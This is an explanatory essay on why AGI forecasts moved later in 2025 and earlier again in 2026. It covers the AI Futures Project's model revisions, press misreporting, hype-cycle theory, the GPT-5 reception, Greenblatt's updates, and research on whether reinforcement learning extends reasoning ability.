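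Kokotajlo and Lifland paid titotal $500 for pointing out errors, but still considered superhuman coders by 2027 a serious possibility. They also thought their model was the best available and challenged critics to build a better one. Titotal replied that the lack of a better model doesn't make a poor one a good basis for decisions, and that people should look for plans that work under extreme uncertainty. Kokotajlo and Lifland didn't at first expect the critique to move their medians much, but Lifland later added that it plausibly could.

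### The AI Futures Model of December 2025

The team replaced both models at the end of the year. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) uses the same equations to track AI research through three stages.

The first stage ends with an Automated Coder (AC), which could replace a leading AI company's entire coding staff, meaning the company would progress as fast with these AIs and no human coders as with its human coders and no AI. This milestone is easier to reach than a superhuman coder, because the AIs don't have to be 30 times faster than the best engineer. The model still extends METR's time horizons to a level the forecaster chooses, then adjusts for slower growth in computing power and staff, for AI's contribution to research, and for the possibility that doublings speed up by themselves.

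The second stage runs from there to a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), which can fully automate AI research. To reach it, AI must also acquire research taste, the skill of choosing research directions, picking experiments and learning from the results. This stage is short if AI already has good taste by the time it can do all the coding, and long if a shortage of computing power for experiments slows the company.

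In the third stage, AI improves itself without human researchers, passing TED-AI on the way to superintelligence. The authors call the model's conversion from research ability to general ability very rough. The speed of this stage depends on whether AI's research taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find. If it does, each doubling of research speed takes less time than the last, even with no extra computing power. That happened in 38% of the simulations using Lifland's estimates. With his central estimates, taste alone is not enough, and each doubling takes 20% longer than the one before. In the April 2025 model, each doubling took about 30% less time than the one before.

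### Where the extra years came from

With Lifland's central estimates, the new model gives December 2031 for a superhuman coder. That is a little over three years later than the old time-horizon model gave with a constant doubling time, and about five years later than it gave with a shrinking (superexponential) one. The AI Futures Project breaks down the five-year difference. That comparison is fairer because the new model's central case is also superexponential.

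| Change to the model | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| Less help from AI before coding is fully automated | 2 years |
| Slower growth in computing power and staff | 1 year |
| Research also needs computing power for experiments | 1 year |
| New estimates for time horizons and other inputs | 1 year |

The two-year item had two causes. First, the old model left out diminishing returns. In it, a permanent doubling of research effort by AI made software improve twice as fast permanently, but in practice each further improvement tends to be harder to find. Second, the model overestimated how much AI would help in the years before it could do all the coding. The coding mistake caused about half of that overestimate, and an optimistic choice of formula caused the rest.

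The change for experiments also reduces the benefit of having more AI workers, because a company with thousands of extra AI programmers still has to wait for chips to run their experiments on.

Only 0.6 of the five years clearly came from new data, which showed time horizons at an 80% success rate growing more slowly than Lifland's central estimates implied. Even that figure leaves out the good results of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at a 50% success rate. The year attributed to slower growth in computing power and staff may partly reflect news too, but the breakdown doesn't show whether it does. If all of that year and all of the last item were news, news would account for two of the five years. The other three came from corrections the team could in principle have made in April 2025.

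The forecasters' own estimates moved less than the model's. In April, Lifland expected a superhuman coder in 2030 and AGI a year later. By January 2026, he expected an Automated Coder in mid-2032 and AGI two and a half years after that. About two years of his 3.5-year change came from the later coding milestone, and a year and a half came from a longer gap between that milestone and AGI. This somewhat understates the change in his coding forecast, because an Automated Coder is an easier target than a superhuman coder. Lifland had already allowed for mistakes in the old model, so he had to change his forecast less when they were found than a reader who had trusted the model's output.

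Lifland also adjusted the new model's dates. He put the Automated Coder a year and a half later than the model did, mainly because the model might have unknown faults and AI companies might run short of training data. He put AGI a year and a half earlier than the model did, because the model didn't include the ways AI could speed up chip design, manufacturing and the wider economy.

Kokotajlo felt that an Automated Coder couldn't be more than five years away, but he moved his forecast later because he decided that the model was more likely to be right than his instincts. The result still depended heavily on the superexponential curve that titotal had criticised. With his other estimates unchanged, a constant doubling time put the Automated Coder in 2034, five years later than his superexponential version. If the constant doubling time was instead about four months, the faster pace seen in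 recent models, the date was 2030. He suspected that this pace wouldn't last, because companies had rapidly scaled up reinforcement learning and would soon find it too expensive to keep doing so.

When the model came out, Kokotajlo also wrote that he had private information pointing to somewhat shorter timelines, and that he expected to move his dates earlier within a few months. If he meant that he expected his probabilities to shift that way on average, he should have moved them at once, by conservation of expected evidence. In 2026, both authors did move their dates earlier.

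### How the press made the change look bigger

In early January 2026 several news outlets reported that Kokotajlo had pushed back his forecast of when AI might destroy humanity. The Guardian wrote that his team now expected fully autonomous coding in the early 2030s, "as opposed to 2027", and superintelligence in 2034. The Irish Examiner ran the same story as *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*.

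The old date was the authors' modal year, while the new ones were the model's output with every input set to its median. The newspapers had also taken the new dates from a website that showed results for Lifland's estimates by default, and attributed them to Kokotajlo. Kokotajlo's AGI median had moved by about two and a half years since April 2025, but a reader who saw "2027" become "2034" would have thought it had moved by seven.

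The Guardian did mention that 2027 was only a "most likely" guess and that some of the team had longer timelines. It also quoted Kokotajlo saying that their timelines were already longer than 2027 when AI 2027 was published. The business magazine Inc. made a worse error in *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* (2026), which begins by claiming that Kokotajlo had predicted the world would end in April 2027. He had made no such prediction, and even in the scenario's worse ending, people survive until 2030.

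The AI Futures Project published a correction on 27 January, naming the Guardian, the Independent, Inc., the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror. The Washington Post had also compared the old most likely year with Kokotajlo's new medians. The authors accepted some of the blame because they had not displayed their old medians or their new most likely year prominently. They changed the website to show Kokotajlo's estimates by default and added a paragraph about uncertainty to the scenario's foreword. In a discussion of the correction, the AI Futures Project said it had contacted all the publications. Only one replied, and it denied making a mistake.

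## The view that forecasts overshot on hype and then corrected

Kokotajlo and Lifland recorded which errors and arguments changed their dates, but most people who changed their minds about AGI in 2025 left no such record. They may have got carried away. In late 2024 and early 2025, OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1 and o3, impressed people so much that many expected AGI sooner than the evidence allowed. Confident statements from company leaders, and then the popularity of *AI 2027*, added to the excitement. Expectations fell again when the new models were less useful in daily life than people had hoped and GPT-5 disappointed many people in August.

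The Metaculus record gives this view some support. Between December 2024 and June 2025, the median forecast for the arrival of general AI moved sharply earlier and then even more sharply later, which looks more like excitement wearing off than a measured response to evidence.

### Why expectations can outrun a technology

The best-known account of this pattern is the hype cycle, a curve that the research firm Gartner introduced in 1995 and uses to advise companies on when to invest in new technologies. After a breakthrough, expectations rise to a "peak of inflated expectations", then fall into a "trough of disillusionment" when early products disappoint. They recover gradually as people learn what the technology is good for, and level off once it becomes mainstream. Gartner says the full cycle often takes three to five years, and that some technologies never complete it.

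*Opinion formation dynamics* (2018), a mathematical study of collective disillusionment, separates expectations driven by hype from the maturity of the technology itself. People catch enthusiasm from each other, then lose it when the first working versions fall short. The technology can keep maturing while this happens, so forecast AGI dates could move later even in a year of steady progress.

*The role of expectation in innovation evolution* (Shi and Herniman, 2023) explains the early rise and fall by distinguishing emotional expectations from logical ones. Emotional expectations are vague about what a technology will do and when. They take little effort to form, so they spread quickly, and people drop them just as quickly. Logical expectations are specific claims about the near future, which people adopt and give up more slowly. When a technology is new, there is little evidence to reason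 from, so emotional expectations dominate. Hopeful ones do best, because people tend to gamble when the odds of success are low. As working products supply evidence, logical expectations displace the hopes that don't match it.

Shi and Herniman draw on a study by Alkemade and Suurs of several thousand public statements about alternative fuels in the Netherlands between 2000 and 2008. The study found signs of a hype cycle for all three fuels it covered. Positive statements outnumbered negative ones, and their number rose and fell much like Gartner's curve.

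This account fits the public reception of reasoning models fairly well. At first people had seen striking demonstrations but knew little about how far the gains would carry over to ordinary work, and by autumn they had months of experience with the models. The account fits forecasts less well, because a scored forecast of a precisely defined event, like those on Metaculus, is closer to an expectation based on reasoning, which should change more slowly than public enthusiasm.

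### How well real technologies fit the curve

The evidence for the full curve is weak. *A simple interpretation of the growth of scientific/technological research impact* (2014) noted that researchers had hardly been able to confirm it by experiment. Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, looked for hype cycles in Gartner's databases and found results that didn't match Gartner's reports. The writer David Gerard complains that the curve has no basis in empirical studies and that it lets promoters of failed technologies believe that success is inevitable.

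The investor Michael Mullany reviewed 20 years of Gartner's annual charts to see how well the predictions had held up. The answer in ICON Ventures' *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Gartner Hype Cycles* is "Not that well." According to the summary in *Worth Reading* (2020), Mullany found that many technologies died, while others progressed unnoticed.

The Economist's *Artificial intelligence is losing hype*, first published in August 2024, extended Mullany's work. It estimated that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go through excitement and despondency to widespread adoption. Cloud computing became widespread without a bust, and solar power seems to be doing the same. The article also estimated that six in ten technologies that fall into the trough never recover. If the four in ten that recover make up the fifth that complete the cycle, about half of all breakthrough technologies enter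 the trough.

*Hype and Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2025) cites a more favourable analysis of 151 emerging technologies, in which most followed the general shape of the curve, though generative AI was not among them. The studies may disagree partly because expectations are hard to measure. Researchers have counted patents, news coverage and web searches, which are not quite the same as what people expect. The management scholar Ethan Mollick told The Economist that the data are "vibe-based", which makes it hard to say anything definite.

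The hype explanation of 2025 requires only a boom and a bust. If about half of technologies go through both, a bust after the excitement of early 2025 would have been unsurprising, though nobody could have reliably predicted it.

The timing is a bigger problem for this view. Gartner (2024) announced in August that generative AI was already "over the Peak of Inflated Expectations", and The Economist described investors losing faith in AI the same month. OpenAI released o1 a few weeks later, and AGI dates then moved earlier, while generative AI was declining on Gartner's chart. Perhaps companies' hopes of profit and people's expectations of AGI follow separate cycles, or reasoning models started a new cycle. But if every important release can start its own cycle, the curve will fit any sequence of events.

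### What hype would look like in the forecasts

If hype pulled dates too early, expectations at the start of 2025 should have been too high for what AI went on to do. In the written version of his 80,000 Hours episode, Wiblin describes a study of predictions made at that time by people relatively optimistic about AI capabilities. Their forecasts of AI's test scores were about right on average. They expected the combined annual revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion, but it reached about $30 billion.

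So these people did not have inflated expectations for the coming year. Their AGI dates could still have been too early, because someone can correctly predict next year's test scores but misjudge how close those scores are to AGI. But if hype distorted their forecasts, it distorted only the longer-range ones, which are the hardest to check.

If hype shortened timelines, they should also lengthen later without a setback in AI to explain it. The best AI systems rarely get worse, so a setback here means progress that falls short of what people expected. Someone who thought AI's time horizon would quadruple in a year has good reason to lengthen their timeline if it only doubles. To show hype, one would therefore need evidence that people moved their dates later even though progress kept up with their expectations, not just that they did so while AI was improving.

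If mood drives forecasts, the two should move in the same direction at about the same time. The release of GPT-5 is a good test, since opinion in the press and on social media turned within days.

### The reception of GPT-5

According to *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence*, anticipation for GPT-5 had been growing since GPT-4 came out in March 2023. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2024 that the project was late because its scale was straining OpenAI's computing resources. Altman offered GPT-4.5 as a stopgap in February 2025, then announced a further delay in April and released o3 and o4-mini instead.

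Altman did little to lower expectations. Before GPT-5's launch on 7 August, he posted an image of the Death Star, the planet-destroying space station in *Star Wars*, which got almost six million views. At the launch he compared GPT-3 to a high-school student and GPT-4o to a college student, and said that talking to GPT-5 was like talking to "a legitimate PhD level expert in anything". *Slaughterhouse GPT-5* (2025) reported that day that he also expected "orders of magnitude more gains" to come.

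Users soon found mistakes. *GPT-5 failed the hype test* describes a map of the United States on which GPT-5 had labelled states "New Jefst" and "Krizona". The bars in at least two of OpenAI's graphs didn't match the numbers. OpenAI had also withdrawn older models, and people who had relied on the chatbot for emotional support found the new one cold. More than 4,000 users signed a petition to bring back GPT-4o, and OpenAI restored it.

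The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued for decades that neural networks cannot generalise reliably beyond the examples they learn from. On the day GPT-5 launched, his *GPT-5 hot take* called AGI in 2027 "more and more remote by the day". Two days later, his longer essay *GPT-5* argued that people had seen GPT-3 and GPT-4 as radical advances and had come to expect miracles, but that GPT-5 was barely better than Grok 4, which Elon Musk's xAI had released the month before. Marcus accepted that GPT-5 was "not a terrible model" but said it still broke the rules of chess and misunderstood pictures, much as earlier models had.

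Marcus thought these failures had a common cause. A new study from Arizona State University had called language models' step-by-step reasoning "a brittle mirage" that disappears on problems unlike those in their training, and Marcus had reported a similar weakness in much simpler networks in 1998. He argued that making models even larger would not produce AGI, because neither larger models nor reasoning training had removed the weakness, and that developers should combine neural networks with explicit symbols and models of the world. He dismissed "AGI in 2027" as marketing and listed it with other promises that had disappointed, such as driverless cars, which were available in only a few per cent of the world's cities.

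Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, made a different argument in The New Yorker's *What if A.I. Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?* (12 August 2025). According to Newport's blog post of the same name, the big improvements in GPT-3 and GPT-4 came from pretraining larger models on more text, but after GPT-4 this brought smaller and smaller gains. From autumn 2024, companies turned to post-training, which refines an existing model for particular kinds of task. Newport argues that this raised scores on particular tests but produced no more large leaps in practical ability, so AI might stay at about its present level for a while.

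Other commentators took up the theme, and the mood changed quickly. In The Conversation (2025), the AI researcher Michael Rovatsos suggested that GPT-5 might mark a shift away from building ever more complicated models, but said it was hard to tell whether this would lead towards AGI. Quillette's *ChatGPT-5 and the Limits of Machine Intelligence* (2025) described industry insiders reluctantly admitting that Marcus had a point. In *OpenAI's Waterloo?*, Marcus noted with satisfaction that coverage had changed at outlets including CNN and The New Yorker.

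### Complaints about a product and evidence about AGI

Many of the complaints had no bearing on when AGI would arrive. In Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT-5 Rollout Disaster Ruined My Faith in AGI*, a user who had believed AGI was near describes losing that belief. The reasons include GPT-5's poor performance, but also the loss of features such as the ability to choose a model.

Some of the poor performance also came from a product decision. GPT-5 was two models, one fast and one that reasoned at length, with software that chose between them for each question. Mollick, in a comment reposted by Willison (2025), explained that users who didn't pay or know to choose the better version sometimes got the best AI available and sometimes one of the worst, and that this could change within a single conversation. Two people who tried GPT-5 that week may therefore have been judging different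 models.

Marcus also cited the betting site Polymarket, where OpenAI's chance of having the best model at the end of August fell from 75% to 14% within an hour. But bettors were comparing companies, so the odds would have changed in the same way if GPT-5 had been excellent and a competitor's model even better.

According to Marcus, many people sincerely expected GPT-5 to be AGI. How much they should have changed their minds depends on how strongly they expected it. Suppose someone gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2030, including a 20% chance that GPT-5 would be it. If they then learned only that GPT-5 was not AGI, their estimate for 2030 should have fallen to 37.5%. If they had given GPT-5 only a 1% chance, it should have fallen to about 49.5%. The launch could therefore shock an excited member of the public but barely change the forecast of someone whose median was in the 2030s.

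The arguments about generalisation and pretraining are relevant to AGI dates, but they didn't depend on GPT-5. The slowdown in pretraining had probably already influenced Kokotajlo's revision in February 2025, six months before Newport's article. Newport's suggestion that AI might not get much better for a while was wrong. Within six months, new models from Anthropic and OpenAI were much better at coding and long tasks.

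The critics' dates were also earlier than their tone might suggest. Wiblin cites the policy researcher Helen Toner's observation that Marcus and another prominent sceptic, Yann LeCun, once thought an AI able to replace a human worker was decades away, if it was possible at all. By 2025 they thought it was probably about ten years away. That is roughly 2035, close to the AGI median Lifland gave in January 2026.

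### Wiblin's boom-bust cycle

Wiblin doesn't think GPT-5 explains why forecasters changed their minds. He says the story that the model had failed and progress had stopped circulated mainly among journalists and academics, and had little to do with the technical reasons that persuaded people in the industry. He also thinks the earlier excitement ran "a touch ahead of what people actually believed". By his reckoning, *AI 2027* has a superhuman coder arriving a year and a half earlier than its authors expected. For Lifland, the gap was about three years.

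Wiblin recorded this in late January 2026. In a February update to the written version, he reported that the mood had completely reversed. Anthropic and OpenAI had released Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex on the same day, and Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, had become hugely popular over the winter holidays. Wiblin concluded that discussion of AI has "a pronounced boom-bust cycle". He thought that both the swing from urgency in February 2025 to calm in October and the swing back had probably gone too far. In January he had argued that AI itself had been getting gradually more useful every month for years.

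Wiblin also suggests that mood can swing without anyone being foolish. People adopt a tool when it becomes good enough to be worth using, so steady improvement can cause a sudden burst of adoption. Suppose programmers find a coding assistant worthwhile only if it gets nine tasks in ten right. An improvement from 80% to 85% would change almost nothing in their work, but an equal improvement from 88% to 93% would change a great deal, and they would feel that progress had suddenly sped up.

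Wiblin doesn't always separate mood from forecasts. He calls the 28-month rise in the Metaculus median during 2025 "a fair reflection of the mood in the AI industry". If the median is the measure of mood, it can't also be evidence that mood drives forecasts.

### Whether forecasts followed the mood

The table sets the change in the Metaculus median beside the mood of each period, as Wiblin and the press described it.

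| Period | Mood | Change in the median for general AI |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 to February 2025 | Excitement over o1 and o3 | 21 months earlier |
| February to June 2025 | Huge public interest in *AI 2027* | At least 33 months later |
| June to mid-October 2025 | Disappointment with GPT-5 | Between two months earlier and nine months later |
| January to late February 2026 | Excitement over new coding models | 7 months earlier |

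The median followed the mood closely only in the first period. It lengthened sharply while *AI 2027* was gaining readers, so the scenario's popularity can't have caused the shortening on Metaculus. The median changed only slightly, if at all, during the uproar over GPT-5. By late February 2026, when Wiblin thought the mood had completely changed direction, the median had reversed only seven months of the previous year's lengthening. There are few readings, so the record could be missing some short-lived swings.

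Individual forecasters' revisions only partly fit the hype view. Kokotajlo's median didn't move earlier after o1 and o3, and in February 2025 he moved it later, while others were at their most excited. Lifland's revisions fit better at first, since his median moved from 2035 to 2031 between mid-2024 and April 2025. But he then moved it later, largely because of corrections to his models. Excitement might have made people slow to look for mistakes in models that gave early dates, though Lifland had allowed for such mistakes from the start.

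Peter Wildeford's forecast may fit this view better. He concluded in his review that GPT-5 was not the "massive smash" people had been looking for, and during 2025 he moved his AGI forecast to a later date. It is unclear whether GPT-5 was the reason. Benjamin Todd moved his forecast to an earlier date that year, even though the public mood was the same.

A simple story of hype and correction also doesn't easily explain how much forecasts lengthened. If people were only undoing an overreaction, their dates should have returned to roughly where they started. Instead, by January 2026 the Metaculus median was 22 months later than in December 2024. Hype can explain the extra months only if people also overreacted to the disappointment, which both Gartner's trough and Wiblin's account allow for.

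If overshoots can happen in both directions, though, almost any record of forecasts will fit this view. Suppose a forecaster revises a date ten times, tossing a coin each time to decide whether to move it earlier or later. There is about a 95% chance that the record will include a shortening, a later lengthening, and another shortening after that. Anyone free to choose where each phase begins could call that boom, bust and boom. A fair test needs an advance prediction of how far dates will move and by when. Newport notes that Marcus had predicted for years that GPT-5 would disappoint, but that prediction was about a product and didn't concern anyone's AGI date.

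Wiblin's update came closer to a real test, because if the excitement of February 2026 was an overshoot, forecasts should have shifted to later dates afterward. The Metaculus median did shift later by five months between mid-March and June, but in the second half of the year it fell to November 2030, 29 months earlier than in late February. Wiblin gave no size or deadline for a correction, so one could still come. But anyone who had discounted the February excitement as hype would have moved further from the median Metaculus reached in the second half of the year.

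## The view that new evidence justified later dates

Forecasters may have had good reason to change their minds in 2025. When the year began, OpenAI had shown that reinforcement learning could make a language model much better at reasoning, and companies were about to spend far more on this training, which made very fast progress plausible. By August, AI had improved quickly but not that quickly, so anyone who had allowed for a surge had reason to give a later date. On this view, both the earlier and later dates were reasonable when people gave them.

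### How good progress can lengthen a timeline

Suppose a forecaster in January 2025 considers two scenarios. In the first, a surge, AI improves far faster than before, and AGI is 80% likely by 2030. In the second, AI keeps improving at its usual quick pace, and AGI is 20% likely by 2030. The forecaster thinks a surge is 25% likely, so the overall chance of AGI by 2030 is 0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 20% = 35%.

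The forecaster also thinks there is an 80% chance that an AI will reach an eight-hour time horizon by August if there is a surge, and a 20% chance if progress continues at its usual pace. When August arrives, no AI has reached eight hours.

| Scenario | Probability in January | Chance of falling short of eight hours | Probability in August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surge | 25% | 20% | 8% |
| Usual pace | 75% | 80% | 92% |

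Multiplying the first two columns gives 5% and 60%, and scaling these up to total 100% gives the August figures. The chance of AGI by 2030 is now about 25%. It would have risen to 54% if AI had reached eight hours. Falling short was 65% likely, so the average of the two chances, weighted by how likely each result was, is the original 35%, as conservation of expected evidence requires.

AI progress never slows in this example. The forecaster's dates move later only because the surge has become less likely. A forecaster who had given the surge a 2% chance would have moved only from 21% to 20%.

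The hype explanation also fits this arithmetic. The disagreement is over whether the January estimate of 25% was sensible or a product of excitement, and the August revision looks the same either way.

### Ryan Greenblatt's update in August 2025

Greenblatt, whose views helped move Kokotajlo's forecast that month, made this kind of revision in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025). He estimated when AI would be able to do all AI research and development without people, a milestone he expects before AGI.

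Greenblatt had taken the possibility of a surge seriously because reinforcement learning had so much room to grow. His *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (Redwood Research, May 2025) cites OpenAI's statement that o3 used ten times as much computing power for reinforcement learning as o1. He guessed that companies already had enough chips to scale up reinforcement learning about 30 times further.

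Greenblatt thought that if that had worked very well, AI might have reached an eight-hour time horizon on METR's tasks by August. METR measured GPT-5 at a little over two hours. Time horizons had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 days over the longer run, so progress was roughly 50% faster than its historical rate. But at that pace, eight hours was about eight months away. Greenblatt also suspected that o3 had brought a one-off jump and that progress since then had been closer to the old rate. He expected doublings of about 170 days for the next two years.

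| Full automation of AI research and development | Greenblatt at the start of 2025 | Greenblatt in August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| By the start of 2029 | 25% | About 15% |
| By the start of 2033 | 50% | 45% |

Full automation by 2029 now seemed unlikely to Greenblatt because too many steps would have to happen quickly. AI would probably have to complete month-long tasks 80% of the time by the start of 2028, which would require the length of tasks it could complete to double every 96 days. He gave that a 25% chance. From that point, he expected AI to take about two more years to become able to do all research engineering, and another three to 18 months to become able to do the rest of the research.

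Most of the change was at the early end of his forecast. He cut his probability of automation by 2029 by two-fifths, but his median moved by only about a year, assuming his new probabilities keep rising at the same rate after 2033. When a reader asked whether he was overreacting to a single model, he replied on the Redwood Research blog that the update "isn't mostly from GPT-5". The launch of GPT-5 had prompted him to write up what he had learned that year.

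Steady progress is also evidence against a stall, and Greenblatt thought this was some reason to consider automation by 2033 more likely. Adding a stall to the earlier example shows how one result can push a forecast in both directions. Suppose a result that fell short of eight hours but still showed quick improvement was 80% likely at the usual pace and 20% likely in each of the other scenarios.

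| Scenario | Probability in January | Probability in August | Chance of AGI by 2030 | Chance of AGI by 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surge | 25% | 10% | 80% | 90% |
| Usual pace | 50% | 80% | 20% | 60% |
| Stall | 25% | 10% | 0% | 10% |

This forecaster's overall chance of AGI by 2030 falls from 30% to 24%, while the chance by 2035 rises from 55% to 58%. Greenblatt judged that the missing surge mattered more in his own case, so he lowered both of his figures.

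### Whether skill on checkable tasks carries over to messy ones

Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding. Wiblin says people in the industry hoped the resulting skills would spread to messier work, just as training models to follow instructions had made them helpful with almost everything users asked for. During 2025, reasoning models became much better at mathematics and coding but still could not book a flight or organise an event. A senior employee at an AI company told Wiblin that this had lengthened their own timeline because it ruled out one route to unexpectedly rapid progress.

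By January 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Code seemed much better at working independently. Wiblin didn't credit this to generalisation, because he thought Anthropic had trained its models specifically on that kind of work. Companies might still reach AGI by training on one kind of work after another, but they would need suitable training tasks for each.

Greenblatt later found that the gap between AI's performance on easily checked work and on messy work was much larger than he had thought. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) looks at software engineering (SWE) tasks that are easy to check and need no new ideas. He estimated that AI's time horizon at a 50% success rate was about 20 times as long on these tasks as on METR's, and perhaps more than 100 times as long. He had expected it to be four times as long.

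Such tasks are easier because companies can use them for training and because an AI can check its own work as it goes, writing tests and fixing the program until it passes. When Greenblatt set AI to work on two very large software projects, it completed what looked like three to 12 months of useful human work. On an AI research task, it made only between a few days' and a little over a week's progress, mainly because it was poor at finding good ideas and choosing between them. He thought AI's judgement was improving much more slowly than its general ability to carry out tasks.

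A commenter on the Alignment Forum version of *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* suggested another reason for the long time horizons. Huge software projects are often easy to split into pieces for workers who know little about the whole, so success on them may be weaker evidence of ability on long tasks that can't be divided.

The sceptics of 2025 were therefore right that skills transfer poorly, but less right to conclude that progress would be slow, because AI went much further on checkable tasks alone than even Greenblatt had expected. How much this speeds up AI research is uncertain, since much of it needs expensive experiments or good judgement.

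### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or draws them out

If reinforcement learning only brings out what a model can already do, its gains might soon run out. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, April 2025) tested that premise by giving models many attempts at each problem and measuring pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts.

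Models did better on a single attempt after reinforcement learning, but the original "base" models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one maths benchmark, a base model given 128 attempts per problem led its trained version by about nine percentage points. In another experiment, training raised accuracy on the first attempt from 26.1% to 42.5% but reduced the share of problems solved within 256 attempts.

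Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning makes a model more reliable on problems it can already solve occasionally, but causes it to lose some rare solutions. Distillation, which trains a model on the worked solutions of a stronger one, did extend the range of problems the model could solve. They described reinforcement learning's failure to do the same as a limit of current methods, which better exploration or larger-scale training might overcome.

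One reply was that base models had reached some right answers by bad reasoning. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) counted a success only if another AI model also judged the reasoning correct. By this measure, the trained model stayed ahead of the base model at every number of attempts up to 1,024. But lucky guesses can't explain all of Yue and colleagues' result. They had read the base model's answers to 25 school maths problems that it rarely solved, and found at least one valid solution to 24 of them. They also saw the same pattern in programming, where a wrong program is unlikely to pass every test.

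In December, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) gave a more convincing answer in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*. They trained small models from scratch, so they knew exactly what each model had seen. The models first learned from problems with two to ten arithmetic steps. Reinforcement learning never increased the share of these problems that the models could solve in 128 attempts. But when reinforcement learning used problems with 11 to 14 steps, which the models could solve only sometimes, the models also improved on problems with 15 to 20 steps. Training on problems far beyond a model's ability did not produce this improvement.

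Difficulty matters because if every attempt at a problem fails, all the attempts get the same score and reinforcement learning gives the model nothing to learn from. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, avoided this by first showing models a few worked solutions to problems at the edge of their ability. The share of problems solved within 256 attempts rose by 9.8 percentage points on average, whereas it fell by half a point with ordinary reinforcement learning.

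Tests of whether models can combine their skills in new ways have given mixed results. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, found that models trained on a number puzzle could solve larger puzzles and puzzles with an unfamiliar structure. *OMEGA* (2025) reports large gains on the maths skills that models practised, but accuracy near zero on most problems that needed a new kind of strategy.

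The question was still open in 2026. In July, *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) reported that ordinary reinforcement learning still lost rare solutions. In November, Qu (2026) argued in *Primitives and Paths* that the answer depends on whether the base model can carry out the individual steps and whether it ever produces a complete solution. In Qu's experiments, some models that had mastered every step learned to combine them only after being given a few examples.

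These experiments used small or medium-sized models, and the leading companies train far larger ones on far more tasks. After Wiblin's episode, several AI researchers objected that reinforcement learning had clearly raised the limit of what models could do. According to the 80,000 Hours update of February 2026, they pointed out that older models almost never completed software tasks longer than about ten minutes, however long they had to think, while newer ones could often handle tasks of several hours. Later in 2026, AI solved open mathematical problems, which is also evidence against a low limit, though it doesn't show which part of the training was responsible.

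The distinction may matter less for AGI dates than participants in the debate suggest. A model becomes much more useful in practice when it goes from finding a solution once in 1,000 attempts to finding it nearly every time, even if it had the ability all along.

### Apple's puzzles

*The Illusion of Thinking*, published in June 2025 by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, argued that reasoning models break down when problems become complex enough. It used four puzzles that could be made harder step by step. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Solving it with n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

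On easy puzzles, ordinary language models did as well as reasoning models or better. Reasoning models did better at medium difficulty, and on hard puzzles the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero. As puzzles approached that difficulty, reasoning models began to write less, although they were well below their output limit. Giving them the method for solving the Tower of Hanoi did not improve their performance. Shojaee and colleagues took these results as a sign of "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

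A flaw in the test caused some of the failures. In the River Crossing puzzle, pairs of people cross a river in a small boat, under rules about who may be left with whom. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, pointed out that Apple had scored models on versions with six or more pairs and a boat for three, which have no solution. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) confirms this with a formula that puts the limit for such a boat at five pairs. The flaw doesn't explain every failure, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet also failed with three pairs, a version that can be solved in 11 moves.

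Lawsen's other objection was that a long list of moves tests patience more than reasoning. He estimated that a model's limit of 64,000 tokens (words or parts of words) leaves room for the moves of a 12- or 13-disk tower. He accepted that most models failed before nine disks, well within the limit, but thought they were choosing to stop early. One wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". When he asked several models for a program to solve a 15-disk tower, which takes 32,767 moves, nearly all their answers were correct, although he ran only a few trials.

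An AI that can write the program but can't list 500 moves without a mistake has a real weakness, but it matters much less once the AI can run the program. Shojaee and colleagues acknowledged that their puzzles represent "a narrow slice of reasoning tasks", and the failures that Lawsen's criticism doesn't explain are weak grounds for changing an AGI forecast.

### Toby Ord on the cost of reasoning

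Ord argued that the gains of 2024 and 2025 would be too expensive to repeat. Reasoning models do better partly because they reason better and partly because they have longer to think. Drawing on Ord's analysis, Wiblin attributes more than two-thirds of the improvement to extra thinking time. Companies could afford to increase thinking time from almost nothing to a minute, but according to Wiblin, there aren't enough chips in the world to give models ten or 100 minutes for ordinary questions. Some AI agents already cost about as much per hour as a human software engineer, so another tenfold increase made little economic sense.

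More reinforcement learning would also require a lot of computing power. Ord estimated that it might use computing power only a millionth as efficiently as pretraining does. In pretraining, a model learns from every word by comparing its prediction with the actual next word. In reinforcement learning, it may write hundreds of pages and then learn only whether its answer was right, which is at most one bit of information. If only one attempt in 100 succeeds, each result carries about 0.08 bits on average, because nearly every result is a failure, as expected.

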